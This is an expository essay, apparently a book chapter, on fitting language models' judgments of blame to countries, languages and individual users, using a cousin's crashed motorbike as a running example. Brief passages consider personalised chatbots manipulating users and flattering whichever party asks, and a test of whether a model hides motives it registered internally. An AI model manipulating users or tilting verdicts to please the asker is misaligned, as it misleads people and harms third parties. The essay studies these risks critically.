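A developer who doesn't want to ask every user about family custom could give each country its own answer. In the earlier example with lenient and strict raters, the pooled reward model favoured the same answer for all users, which was to excuse the cousin (A) rather than hold him fully liable (B). If the two groups live in different countries and each country has its own scores, the strict raters' country gets a model that favours B.

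### Naming a country in the prompt

The easiest method is cultural prompting, which names a country in the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested it on five OpenAI models. They asked each model ten questions from international values surveys, on subjects such as happiness and respect for authority. They used the answers to place the model on a two-dimensional map with 107 countries, each placed according to its own people's answers. Then they asked again, telling the model that it was an average person born and living in a given country, and checked whether it moved closer to that country on the map.

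In the final 2024 version of the study, the prompt helped for 71% of countries with GPT-4o, 78% with GPT-4 and 81% with GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4o's average distance from a country fell from 2.42 to 1.57. Naming the country reduced the distance from 4.10 to 0.36 for Jordan, but increased it from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland, where GPT-4o's default answers were already close to those of Finns.

Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the test on five models with downloadable weights. They also used software that generates prompt wordings, tests them on some of the countries and keeps the one that brings the model's answers closest to the local ones. The table gives average distances, and the last column covers only countries not used in the search.

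| Model | No country named | "You are a citizen of X" | Best search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

Naming the country helped every model on average, and the search further improved all but one. But Eren and colleagues tested the prompts on new countries using the same ten questions that the software had optimised for, so a prompt that does well here might not improve advice about a wrecked motorbike. They warn that a shorter distance on the map does not necessarily mean appropriate behaviour in open conversation.

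The effect of naming a country in a prompt also depends on the prompt's language. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) reports that naming the United States or China reduced the total distance from the two countries by 18.7% in English prompts but by only 4.9% in Chinese ones. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), which covers eight models and six countries, cultural prompting brought seven of the models closer to the countries overall, though the results for France were worse than expected.

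Switching to the local language without naming a country is not a reliable substitute. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, point out that a model can be fluent in a language without reflecting the values of the people who speak it. Language can still change the advice. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, models judged a friend's depression more severe and recommended a therapist more often when they read about the symptoms in English than when they read the same information in Chinese. A bilingual owner might similarly get different verdicts on his cousin depending on which language he uses.

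Only one of these studies comes close to testing moral judgment. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) gave models sentences such as "In Chile, divorce is…", compared the probabilities of an approving and a disapproving ending, and checked the results against surveys. The larger survey asked people in 55 countries how justifiable they found 19 kinds of behaviour. The correlation with that survey was 0.44 for Gemma 9B, 0.04 for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B and −0.33 for Llama 2 70B. GPT-4o did much better, but it gave numerical ratings directly, so its result isn't comparable. All of these models are now old. The survey questions also cover whole categories of behaviour, such as cheating on taxes, and don't specify whether the person meant to do it.

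### Training on one country's ratings

To make a regional fine-tune, developers train a general reward model further on comparisons from one country, then use its scores to train a local version of the language model. They need a separate version for each country, and enough local ratings to train it.

Oh and colleagues developed Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization (SCPO) to make better use of small amounts of local data. They used PRISM ratings from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They left out the United States and Britain, whose views they treated as the majority's.

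SCPO has two steps. The filter keeps a comparison only if the general model gives the local rater's choice a probability below τ, which is 0.5 in the simplest version. (This τ has nothing to do with the penalty discussed earlier.) With τ at 0.5, only choices that the general model would have got wrong remain. The next step gives each remaining comparison a weight:

W = min(exp((r(chosen) − r(rejected))/β), 1)

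Here r is the general model's score and β controls how fast the weight falls. With β at 1, a choice that goes against the general model by one point has a weight of 0.37, and one that goes against it by three points has a weight of 0.05.

The two steps have opposite effects on the strict raters' preference for B. These raters choose B 80% of the time, and suppose the general model scores A 1.39 higher. The filter discards every comparison in which they chose A, so their preference for B looks unanimous. Weighting without the filter keeps every comparison but multiplies the weight of each choice of B by exp(−1.39), or 0.25. Eighty choices of B then count as twenty, the same as the twenty choices of A, so the best-fitting scores for A and B are equal. The country's reward model would have no preference, even though its raters clearly wanted the cousin to pay. With both steps, only choices of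 B remain, each at a quarter of full weight, and the result depends on how long training runs.

The table gives accuracy at predicting which answer local raters chose, averaged over the seven countries. The middle column covers only the comparisons where those raters disagreed with the general model.

| Further training | Small model, all comparisons | Small model, local disagreements | Tülu 3, all comparisons |
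|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 0% by definition | 62.6% |
| All local ratings, unweighted | 62.1% | 27.4% | 62.9% |
| Filter only | 46.9% | 63.0% | 39.1% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% | 63.0% |
| Larger disagreements weighted more | 56.6% | 46.7% | 61.8% |
| Filter and weighting, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% | 61.8% |

SCPO's tuned version beat ordinary further training by 1.3 points on the small model. On Tülu 3, a larger and newer model, the best version gained about 0.2 points. The largest gain, nearly seven points, was in Mexico, with the small model and untuned settings. Filtering comparisons worked better than discarding the same number at random (63.7% against 60.3%).

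The middle column matters more for norms of fault. When local raters disagreed with the general model, the tuned model still matched the general model 71% of the time. Oh and colleagues wanted a balanced model and did not aim for a high score here, since some large disagreements may be errors or harmful preferences. Still, a regional model that rarely follows local raters when they disagree with the general model does little to represent their region.

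It is also unclear how much of the improvement is cultural. The baselines used either the country's own PRISM ratings or none, so the gain could come partly from training on PRISM's conversations. Training the Chilean model on Canadian ratings would help separate the two effects.

SCPO did much better on survey questions about public affairs in four countries, where the match with local opinion rose from 83.0 to 89.7 out of 100. The researchers chose those countries because SCPO had already done best there on PRISM. Even so, the score for Australia fell slightly.

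### Giving one model the country or the norm

A country-conditioned reward model, r(question, answer, country), scores an answer given the question and a country. Developers can train it on ratings from all countries, each labeled with the rater's country. The model can learn once, from all the raters, that a clear answer is better than a confused one, and learn separately that people in Kanazawa and Detroit want different things from a foreman. To score answers for another country, a developer changes the country in the input instead of switching models.

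In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a model of this kind for 19 cultures. They collected 1,636 norms from three existing datasets on cultural knowledge, food and etiquette. Language models turned these into 4,192 short scenes, each hinting at a norm without stating it. Other models wrote answers, and an AI evaluator that could see the norm rated them. The researchers then trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on the resulting preferences. No one from the 19 cultures supplied the preferences, although human ratings of a sample agreed fairly well with the evaluator's (rank correlation of 0.75).

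In one scene, someone in a German office gets a farewell present from colleagues, and the norm is to open it in front of them. General reward models ranked a warm, polite answer that advised opening it later in private above one that advised opening it on the spot. The CRISP model ranked the two answers the other way round.

The researchers first used reward models to pick the best of 16 answers to each of 222 test questions. A random pick averaged 3.60 out of 5, the best general reward model raised that to 3.83, and the CRISP model, at about a seventeenth of the size, reached 3.92. They then trained language models on the scores. These are the results for a small one, Qwen3-4B, on their own test and on CultureForest, an outside test of social situations:

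| Reward used in training | Own test (out of 5) | CultureForest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.27 | 56.2 |
| General reward model | 3.52 | 24.0 |
| CRISP | 3.69 | 57.6 |
| CRISP with a norm check | 3.86 | 60.3 |

The researchers' own test favours CRISP, because the same kind of AI evaluation produced both its training preferences and its test scores. On CultureForest, the fairer comparison, CRISP's gain without the norm check is small. The drop under the general reward model is so large that badly formatted answers may explain part of it, since Yuan and colleagues attribute a smaller drop in another model to formatting.

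The norm check in the last row is a separate model that takes the norm itself, the answer and its reasoning as input, and estimates the probability that the answer is based on that norm. For the motorbike, a developer could give such a model the rule "whoever borrows something returns it in the condition he received it" without mentioning a country. Where the original model had already identified the norm clearly, training on CRISP scores alone made its answers worse, much as naming Finland did for GPT-4o. The norm check limited this side effect.

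### Written criteria

A judging model can also write out the local standards before it applies them. In the motorbike case, it might write that a borrower in this community pays for repairs even when nobody blames him, and then choose answer C. People from the community could read and correct that sentence, which they couldn't do if the model gave only a score of 1.7.

Zhang and colleagues found that many reward models respond to the language of an answer more than to its cultural content, and they developed a training method called Think-as-Locals. During training, the judging model writes criteria and picks one of two answers. It earns a point for the right choice and loses one for the wrong choice. It also earns more when its criteria make the right choice more probable than it would have been without them. This rewards criteria that lead to the expected verdict, even if local people would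 not accept them.

The Think-as-Locals paper tests its method on its own benchmark, CARB, which has 8,576 questions in ten languages. Each question has one suitable answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. The best existing model averaged 76.5%. On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese questions, Think-as-Locals raised a small model's score from 62.6% to 78.8%. A rival method that also reasons before judging reached 75.5% after training on comparable data, so the new method adds only about three of the sixteen points.

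CARB covers cultural facts, values, safety and idioms. The values questions come from the World Values Survey and were the hardest for every type of model. Most of the unsuitable answers came from models that the researchers had deliberately given information about the wrong culture, so recognizing these answers is a test of knowledge. Answers A, B and C all make sense in the same culture, so a judge has to choose between them on other grounds.

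None of the three projects tests moral responsibility in the sense used here. CRISP mostly tests etiquette and customs, CARB mixes factual knowledge with general values, and SCPO predicts preferences in conversations about contested topics, a few of which may involve blame. A model could do well on all three and still be wrong about whether people in a given country judge an accident more harshly than a failed attempt.

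### One model per person

If individuals within a country differ as much as the studies of blame suggest, developers could adapt models to each user instead of each country. Gârbacea argues that they should. She says a model fitted to an average user suits nobody well, and serves someone with minority views on several questions badly on all of them. Adapting to each person could help such users without making the majority worse off. She cites improvements of 15 to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text.

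The simplest way to personalise a model is to put the user's earlier conversations or stated preferences into the prompt. Developers can also train a small add-on for each user without changing the main model, and one system can run thousands of these add-ons on a single chip. A reward model can also be split into one part that scores what everybody wants, such as accuracy, and another that scores what the individual user wants.

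Gârbacea also describes the risks of adapting a system to each user. A system that has learned which arguments persuade a person can manipulate them. It can infer their politics or health from harmless-looking preferences, and it can reinforce opinions they might otherwise have reconsidered. Auditors would find it harder to check a system that treats everyone differently. She thinks developers can manage these risks by limiting what adapts. Tone, length and technical detail can adapt freely to the user, but adaptation on value-laden subjects needs safeguards such as transparency and user control. Factual accuracy and protection of third parties from harm must stay the same for everyone.

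Her argument that nobody loses works well for tone. If the owner likes short answers and his cousin likes long ones, each can have what he likes. A verdict on the motorbike moves money from one cousin to the other, so it is at least partly one of the third-party effects that she would keep universal.

### National models and company policy

Governments and companies are already building local models, mostly for reasons other than moral norms. Tao and colleagues mention a Swedish version of GPT and a Japanese government project meant to reduce cultural and linguistic bias. Post Today's *ไม่ง้อสหรัฐฯ! เมื่อนานาประเทศทยอยพัฒนา AI Chatbot ขึ้นมาใช้เอง* (2026) reports that countries are developing their own chatbots to rely less on American technology, and lists Falcon from the United Arab Emirates, Sarvam from India, Mistral from France, and Typhoon and OpenThaiGPT from Thailand. South Korea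 has begun testing free AI for the public, according to TechRadar's *‘Other governments will be watching this closely’*.

A nationally owned model does not necessarily reflect local norms. If a national project starts from a foreign model and trains it on translated American ratings, the result may speak fluent Thai but still weigh intent against outcome as the American raters did.

OpenAI lets governments adapt its global model instead of building their own. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that draws on the local curriculum and teaching methods. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with Chile to support AI in public administration, train civil servants and help startups. Neither programme is about how to assign blame.

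OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document that sets out how its models should behave, limits what a local version may change. Localisation in OpenAI's own consumer products should never override any principle above the "guideline" level, except to comply with the law. Guidelines, the lowest level, are defaults that context can override. A norm about who pays for a borrowed motorbike could plausibly count as one, so a local ChatGPT might answer that the borrower should pay. OpenAI also promises more transparency when it adapts a model's behaviour in significant ways, which would help the cousins, who may not suspect that their chatbots apply different rules.

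### Where the country label fails

Most countries in these datasets have very few raters. Oh and colleagues used countries with more than twenty participants and set aside about 15% of them for testing, so accuracy for the countries with the fewest participants could depend on three or four people. Even twenty raters give little evidence of a country's preferences. If a country were evenly split between A and B and twenty of its people each made one choice, one option would win by at least 14 to 6 about one time in nine.

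Developers can stabilize such estimates by mixing in the overall average, but the average then outweighs the local ratings in countries with few raters. Suppose they give it as much weight as 60 local raters. In the example with lenient and strict raters, A's lead over B is −1.39 in the strict country and +0.75 overall. With 20 local raters, the combined estimate is (20 × −1.39 + 60 × 0.75)/80, or about +0.2, so the country's model still scores A higher, the response that excuses the cousin. B takes the lead only when the country has at least 33 raters, which would take longest in small countries.

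More data wouldn't make the country the right unit, because groups within a country can weigh intent differently. In the study by McNamara and colleagues in Fiji, Yasawans gave intent about 70% as much weight as outcome, while Indo-Fijians gave intent about twice as much weight as outcome. A reward model for Fiji that averaged the two groups equally would give intent about 1.4 times as much weight as outcome, so it would treat failed attempts as worse than accidents, as Indo-Fijians do and Yasawans don't. A single intent weight may not fit even one of these groups, because the weight can change with the kind of harm and the purpose of the judgment.

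When groups overlap heavily, a person's country is a poor guide to how they judge. In the comparisons by Plaks and colleagues, a random member of the harsher group gave a higher rating than a random member of the other group 62% to 70% of the time. A model that used nationality to guess which of two people would judge more harshly would therefore be wrong about one time in three. It would also stereotype users, who might never notice because its answers need not mention their country. Yuan and colleagues warn against using their model to make assumptions about people based on cultural identity alone.

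Local versions can also strengthen a local majority. If 70% of a country's raters want borrowers to pay and training magnifies their lead, the other 30% may almost never see their view reflected, and the majority's answer now has the authority of a national one. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that national averages can hide internal minorities and that others could use the same technique to produce regionally tailored misinformation.

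Conditioning on country doesn't fit migrants. PRISM records both where people were born and where they live, and a developer who needs one country has to choose between them. A woman who grew up in Kanazawa and lives in Detroit might want an apology from a careless neighbour but not expect one from her employer. Asking her which norm she has in mind would work better than inferring it from her passport or her phone's location.

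### The owner and his cousin

Now suppose the owner lives in the outcome-weighting country and his cousin in the intent-weighting one, with the same scores as before. Each asks his own regional chatbot. The owner reads that the cousin is fully liable (answer B), and the cousin reads that he owes nothing (answer A). Each gives his answer a 2, but would have given answer C a 1. A developer who looks only at user ratings will conclude that the regional versions are twice as good as a chatbot that gives both men answer C.

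But the cousins can settle the matter in only one way:

| Settlement | Owner | Cousin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the cousin owes nothing | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| B: he is fully liable | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| C: he isn't to blame but pays for the repair | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The ratings of 2 and 2 came from two settlements that can't both happen. Once the cousins have to agree, C is better for the pair than either regional answer, but they may find C harder to reach after each has read that he is entirely in the right. Personalised models could make this worse, because a model that has learned from years of conversation that the owner likes answers that favour him would be even more likely to give him B.

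Developers could test for this by writing the case twice, once as the owner's question and once as the cousin's, keeping the facts and each man's country the same. The tone of the answers may differ, since one man has lost a motorbike and the other is embarrassed. If the amount owed also differs, the model is adjusting the debt to suit whoever is asking.

One fix is to apply the same norm whoever asks, such as the norm of the place where the accident happened. Both cousins would get the same answer, though the rule would favour whichever of them lives there. Courts in the European Union usually decide claims over cross-border accidents by the law of the country where the damage occurred, but borders limit family obligations less clearly than they limit laws.

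A reward model could instead take both men's norms as inputs. If they share a norm, the model applies it. The local answer is right in that case, because two cousins who both think borrowers always pay gain nothing from hearing about other customs. If their norms differ, the model could apply the worst-off rule to the two of them. It would choose C, so both would read that the cousin isn't to blame but should pay for the repair.

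This works because both groups accept C. If the cousin scored it −0.5, as in the earlier variation, one of the two men would rate every answer below neutral, and the model would do better to explain both norms to them than to side with one. The model would also need information that the norms differ. The owner may not think to mention where his cousin grew up, so the model would have to ask.

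## How current models judge responsibility across languages and countries

The owner and his cousin got opposite verdicts because developers had built their chatbots for different countries. But many people use the same global models, which may already favour one country's way of assigning blame. To find out, researchers would need to give a current model matched stories in several languages, varying intent and outcome separately, and compare its answers with those of each language's speakers. No published study seems to have done this. Each existing test covers part of the question, and the one that best isolates the effect of outcomes used models that companies have long since replaced.

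### When only the outcome changes

*Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) repeated eight psychology experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. In one, the model read about a person in a situation that could end badly and estimated how likely that was. It was then told whether harm had followed, and rated how reckless and negligent the person had been and how much blame and punishment he deserved.

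People judged more harshly after a bad outcome, by at most 0.83 standard deviations on any rating. On the same questions, the differences for GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 ranged from 1.43 to 5.97 standard deviations. Gemini Pro's ratings of blame and punishment barely changed with the outcome, but it gave only 28 usable answers.

Part of this gap comes from measuring effects in standard deviations. The models' answers varied only about half as much as people's, so the same shift in points equals nearly twice as many standard deviations. After a rough correction for this, the smallest effect among the three models is about as large as the largest human effect, and the largest model effect is still nearly four times that size.

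In another experiment, the models and the human participants saw both outcomes side by side. People then judged the unlucky person only slightly more negligent than the lucky one, though they still blamed and punished him more. GPT-4 showed no significant difference in negligence but a large one in blame and punishment. Claude 2.1's results, again in standard deviations, were stranger:

| Effect of a bad outcome on | One outcome shown | Both outcomes shown |
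|---|---|---|
| Recklessness | 5.21 | 1.92 |
| Negligence | 5.77 | 1.73 |
| Blame | 4.47 | 6.37 |
| Punishment | 2.86 | 5.62 |

Nobes and colleagues found that people punish bad outcomes mostly because they infer carelessness from them. That can't explain GPT-4's answers in the side-by-side experiment, because it rated both people about equally negligent and still blamed one of them more. The stories never varied what the person intended, so they don't measure how much weight GPT-4 gives to intent compared with outcome.

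### Side effects before and after fine-tuning

Almeida's team also gave the models Knobe's story about a chairman who doesn't care about the environment, and whose decision harms it in one version and helps it in the other. Knobe's participants had mostly called the harm intentional and the help unintentional, and GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro did so every time. A hundred answers from one model are therefore a poor substitute for answers from a hundred people, some of whom would disagree.

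Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for the stage of training at which this pattern appears. They used 80 short stories of the same kind, such as one about Bill, who releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. Each model rated from 0 to 10 how intentional the side effect was. The table shows how much higher the ratings were for harmful side effects than for helpful ones, before and after the developers fine-tuned the model to answer users:

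| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

In an earlier study, 22 people judged 20 of these stories, and their judgments showed a gap of 3.15. Samoans who judged a chief showed the reverse of the American pattern, so the pattern isn't universal. Fine-tuning seems to have moved these models towards the American answer.

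The ratings from before fine-tuning need caution, because a model that has only learned to continue text may not understand a rating question. Its answers sat near the middle of the scale for both kinds of story, which guessing would also produce. As further evidence, the researchers ran a story through both versions of a model and, at a single layer, replaced the fine-tuned version's internal activity with the original's. At the best layer, the gap fell to almost zero in all three models they tested this way. They describe the damage to other abilities as minor, but Mistral's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 0.56 to 0.46, so the replacement affected more than how the model judges side effects.

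Models can also distinguish harm used as a means from harm that is a side effect. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024), both people and GPT-4 rated harm as less permissible and more intended when it was a means to a good end and could have been avoided.

### Reading other people's motives

Current models differ from people in how they identify a person's intention, which they must do before they can weigh it. The evidence comes from a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment nobody received. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports it to the clinic, the authorities or the press.

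*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two groups of people. The models ranked the doctor's character across the four versions much as people did, but they attributed different motives to him. When he reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet, people's ratings of his wish to hurt the colleague rose by 0.66 points on a six-point scale, and their ratings of his wish to help others didn't change. The models' ratings of his wish to hurt showed little consistent change, while their ratings of his wish to help rose by 0.65 to 3.52 points.

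People who suspected the doctor of hostility thought worse of his character. This link was significantly weaker in four of the five models, and close to zero in some of those. The link is related to intent weight, but the people and the models gave both ratings together, so the results don't show that one judgment caused the other.

Newer models also judge the doctor charitably. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, gave the story to Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. When the doctor reported the fraud, all four rated him 0.08 to 1.71 points less hostile than people did, and 0.59 to 1.59 points more concerned for others.

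Wu and Shi tested whether Gemma 4 12B registers a hostile motive internally but has learned not to report it. They trained a simple detector for each motive on short texts that state the motive outright. They then applied the detectors to the model's internal activity just before it answered and compared the readings with the model's own ratings. For hostility and self-interest the two matched, so they found no sign that the ratings left out anything the model had registered. For duty and concern for others, the model's ratings of the doctor were higher than the internal readings.

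Models are much less charitable when a story gives a reason to suspect malice. In a related story about an insurance employee, between 8.5% and 16.3% of people's explanations mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass colleagues, compared with at most 1% of Gemma's. When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to between 55% and 93%. If the motorbike's owner writes that his cousin has resented him for years, a model will probably consider that the crash was deliberate. If he leaves that out, the model may be less likely than his relatives to raise the possibility. Models aren't always more charitable than people, though. Gemma rated the doctor who kept quiet lower than people did on all four motives, including the two good ones.

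Models may also be less sensitive than people to small changes of wording. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that people thought it wrong to set traps for stray cats but fine to set them for rats. People also rated a campaign to free rightfully convicted prisoners as much less moral than one to free wrongfully convicted prisoners, whereas four older models mostly rated the two as equally moral. A single word can also distinguish an accident from deliberate harm, so a model with this weakness would show too small an intent weight. Gemma's response to the grudge suggests that newer models do better, at least when the clue takes up a whole sentence.

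### Responsible, but not penalised

A model can agree with people about who is responsible and still disagree about what should happen as a result. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models stories about two patients who need the same kidney. One patient has no harmful habits, while the other drinks heavily, smokes, takes drugs or eats badly. They tested seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning.

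People and models gave almost the same average rating, 4.42 and 4.43 on a five-point scale, when asked whether the second patient was responsible for the habit. But when they had to allocate the kidney, 67.6% of people gave it to the patient without the habit. Models using extended reasoning did so 9.4% of the time and the other models 24.7%, and most of the models' remaining answers left the choice to chance. The models also rated deciding by past behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9.

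Models were also noticeably less willing than people to say that losing the kidney was the patient's "fault", even when they accepted that he was "responsible". A translator who used one word in place of the other could therefore create an apparent difference between languages.

The study varied what the patient knew, not intent against outcome, but in Cushman's experiments an agent's beliefs were the largest influence on blame. Some patients knew that their habit could damage their kidneys, some could easily have found out, and others had no access to the information. People's ratings hardly changed, but nearly every model configuration assigned much less responsibility to patients who had no way of knowing. If this carries over to other cases, the cousin would get more sympathy from a chatbot than from most people if the brakes had a fault he couldn't have noticed. The human participants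 were mainly from Western countries, so the comparison can't show which country's norm the models come closest to.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested more kinds of case, with 7,639 questions in Chinese and English. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike on either of two abandoned buildings and lets a platoon leader choose. The platoon leader picks one despite knowing that workers are cleaning it. The model rates each person's responsibility and blame as high, medium, low or none. Grok 4.3 did best of 32 models, matching the expected answer 58% of the time.

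That score is modest, given that the researchers kept only questions on which both experts agreed. The experts were two psychologists who labelled both languages, so a high score would not mean that a model judged as ordinary Chinese or English speakers do. The main results also combine the two languages.

In five small models, the researchers could usually detect from internal activity whether a person had acted deliberately and whether he had a duty to prevent the harm. Strengthening either signal made the models assign more responsibility and blame. "Deliberately" refers to the act, so a driver who chooses to speed and hits someone by accident counts as acting deliberately. The result suggests that a role can raise blame in a model, as it did for many of the Japanese people in Hamilton and Sanders's surveys, but it doesn't give an intent weight in the sense used so far.

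### The same case in another language

If a model had absorbed each community's norms from its language, a question in Hindi should get the answer that Hindi speakers would give. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 models with downloadable weights in six languages. One of their datasets, UniMoral, contains moral dilemmas with judgments that people gave separately in each language. Agreement between the models and these people, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was:

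| English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

Models matched English speakers best even when they answered every group in its own language. On a Chinese dataset with Chinese judgments, the models did slightly better in Russian (0.51) than in Chinese. Some of the differences may come from disagreement within the groups, since no model can closely match a group whose members disagree. Still, these figures suggest that people can't assume a model asked in Hindi will answer as a Hindi speaker would.

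The models' explanations differed less than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues had a second model label the ethical theory behind each explanation by Qwen 3.5 27B, one of the best performers. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, was the most common label in every language except Hindi, where duty-based reasoning was. A utilitarian compares the likely results of the available choices and could easily excuse a careful rider whose journey happened to end in a crash, so the utilitarian label doesn't mean that the model had a high outcome weight. A model's explanation may also have little to do with how it reached its verdict.

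*Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) gave models a questionnaire on moral values in eight languages. It found that GPT-4o-mini did about equally well in the languages of WEIRD and other countries, while smaller open models did better in those of WEIRD countries.

In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, the economist Powdthavee (2026) asked why models' answers differ between languages. He suspected that people who live with corrupt officials write about bribery and tax evasion differently from people who trust their government, and that models learn this from the text. He gave six leading models dilemmas in nine languages, from Danish to Bengali, and had them rate the acceptability of each act from 1 to 5. When the question named the problem openly, such as an informal payment to an official for a permit, ratings differed between languages no more than they did on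 private matters such as deceiving a friend.

Powdthavee then wrote versions that left the institutional problem unstated. Answers to these varied more between languages than answers about private matters did, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). He thinks obvious keywords trigger a standard response from safety training, which hides the differences between languages. But his main planned test, which directly compared the versions that stated the problem with those that didn't, fell short of significance (p = 0.086).

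The link with real institutions is even weaker. Answers did not reliably differ more between languages from countries with very different institutions (a correlation of 0.16, p = 0.21). The correlation was significantly higher for the vague questions than for the open ones, but that test treats the 36 language pairs as independent, although they all come from the same nine languages.

The differences between languages were also small. Even on the vague question where they were largest, the languages' average ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.34 on the five-point scale. Ratings varied least on favouring relatives over better-qualified people, with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.05 on two of the three vague versions. If kinship shapes moral judgment, we would expect people to differ on this question, but the study has no human ratings of the same cases, so it can't show whether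 the models are missing a real difference. All the acts were also deliberate, and a model that rates bribes similarly in nine languages might not do the same for accidents.

### Estimating what other people value

A chatbot could avoid imposing its own norm by telling the owner what families like his usually expect, but this helps only if its description is accurate. In *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict how people in 48 countries would answer a questionnaire on moral values, and compared the predictions with answers from 90,802 people. The predictions were more accurate for Western countries than for others, and were especially inaccurate for the Middle East.

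*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026), an article about the research, reports that the models (including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o) overestimated how much people in countries such as the United States and Australia care about morality in general, and underestimated it for countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The researchers repeated the test in nine countries with the questionnaire and prompts in local languages, and the models still underestimated how much non-Western populations care about morality. All the participants answered online, so they may be better educated and more connected to the rest of the world than other people in their countries.

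These models are old, and the questionnaire covers values such as loyalty and purity but doesn't ask about accidents. The result still matters for answer D, which describes several families' customs instead of choosing one. If a model underestimates how much Moroccans care about fairness, its neutral-looking description of what a Moroccan family would expect may be wrong, and a user from elsewhere would have no way to notice.

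### How a norm gets into a model

A model's training text is the most obvious possible source of its judgments about responsibility. Farid and colleagues traced more than 26,000 responses to training data and found that only about 3% of the wording matched word for word. The kinds of source they retrieved varied considerably with the language of the answer. So models don't seem to be reproducing memorized statements of local moral rules, though they could still have learned a general attitude from millions of pages. If that attitude comes mostly from English pages, it may also affect their answers in Hindi.

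If Raimondi and colleagues are right that the tendency to see harmful side effects as intentional becomes strong only after fine-tuning, the original text can't fully explain it. They suggest that the text contains a weak form of the tendency, and that training a model to give consistent answers people like strengthens it. Their experiment doesn't separate the effect of imitating examples from the effect of learning from ratings. Mohammad Atari, one of Zewail's co-authors, also suspects both the text and the way developers make chatbots "appropriate". Dolan adds that developers often rely on Western reviewers for this work.

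Instructions to raters could also affect a model's judgments, whatever the raters themselves believe. If a company told its raters to mark down answers that accuse people without evidence, the model would learn to describe the whistleblower kindly even if every rater privately thought he wanted revenge. Adding raters from more countries wouldn't change this, because they would all be following the same rule. Wu and Shi's readings from Gemma make it unlikely that such training only stops the model from expressing a suspicion it has already formed, but the training could have stopped it from forming one.

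Developers' written principles can have the same effect. Almeida and colleagues describe how Anthropic trained Claude 2.1 partly by having it criticise and revise its own answers against a list of principles, then training it on the results. A principle could affect blame without mentioning intent or outcome. If it asked for compassion, a model that first held the cousin fully liable might revise its answer to tell the owner that accidents happen. Anthropic still trains its models towards a written constitution. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the norm on who pays for an accident could vary by country in the company's own products only if it counts as a default or the law requires the change.

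Hosseini and colleagues doubt that training explains all of the models' preference for chance in the kidney cases, because the models actively called the alternative unfair and extended reasoning didn't bring their answers closer to people's. But training can teach a model a view about fairness as easily as it can teach it to avoid a subject, and a model that reasons for longer may just apply that view more consistently.

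### A flooded flat and a runaway van

Suppose a tenant's washing-machine hose bursts while he is at work and floods the flat below. The hose was new, and he couldn't have known it was faulty. He asks a chatbot whether he should pay for his neighbour's ceiling. If the chatbot treats ignorance as the models in the kidney study did, it will tell him he bears little responsibility, and he may conclude that he owes nothing. Many of the Kanazawa residents in Hamilton's survey would probably have wanted him at least to apologise, and perhaps to pay, without thinking he had done wrong.

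The kidney study doesn't show how a model would answer questions about repair, because a kidney is a scarce benefit, while the money for a ceiling is a debt. The tenant can get a more useful answer by asking separately whether he was at fault, what his lease and the local law require, and what neighbours in his building usually do. Asking only "is this my fault?" gives a model little prompting to mention an apology.

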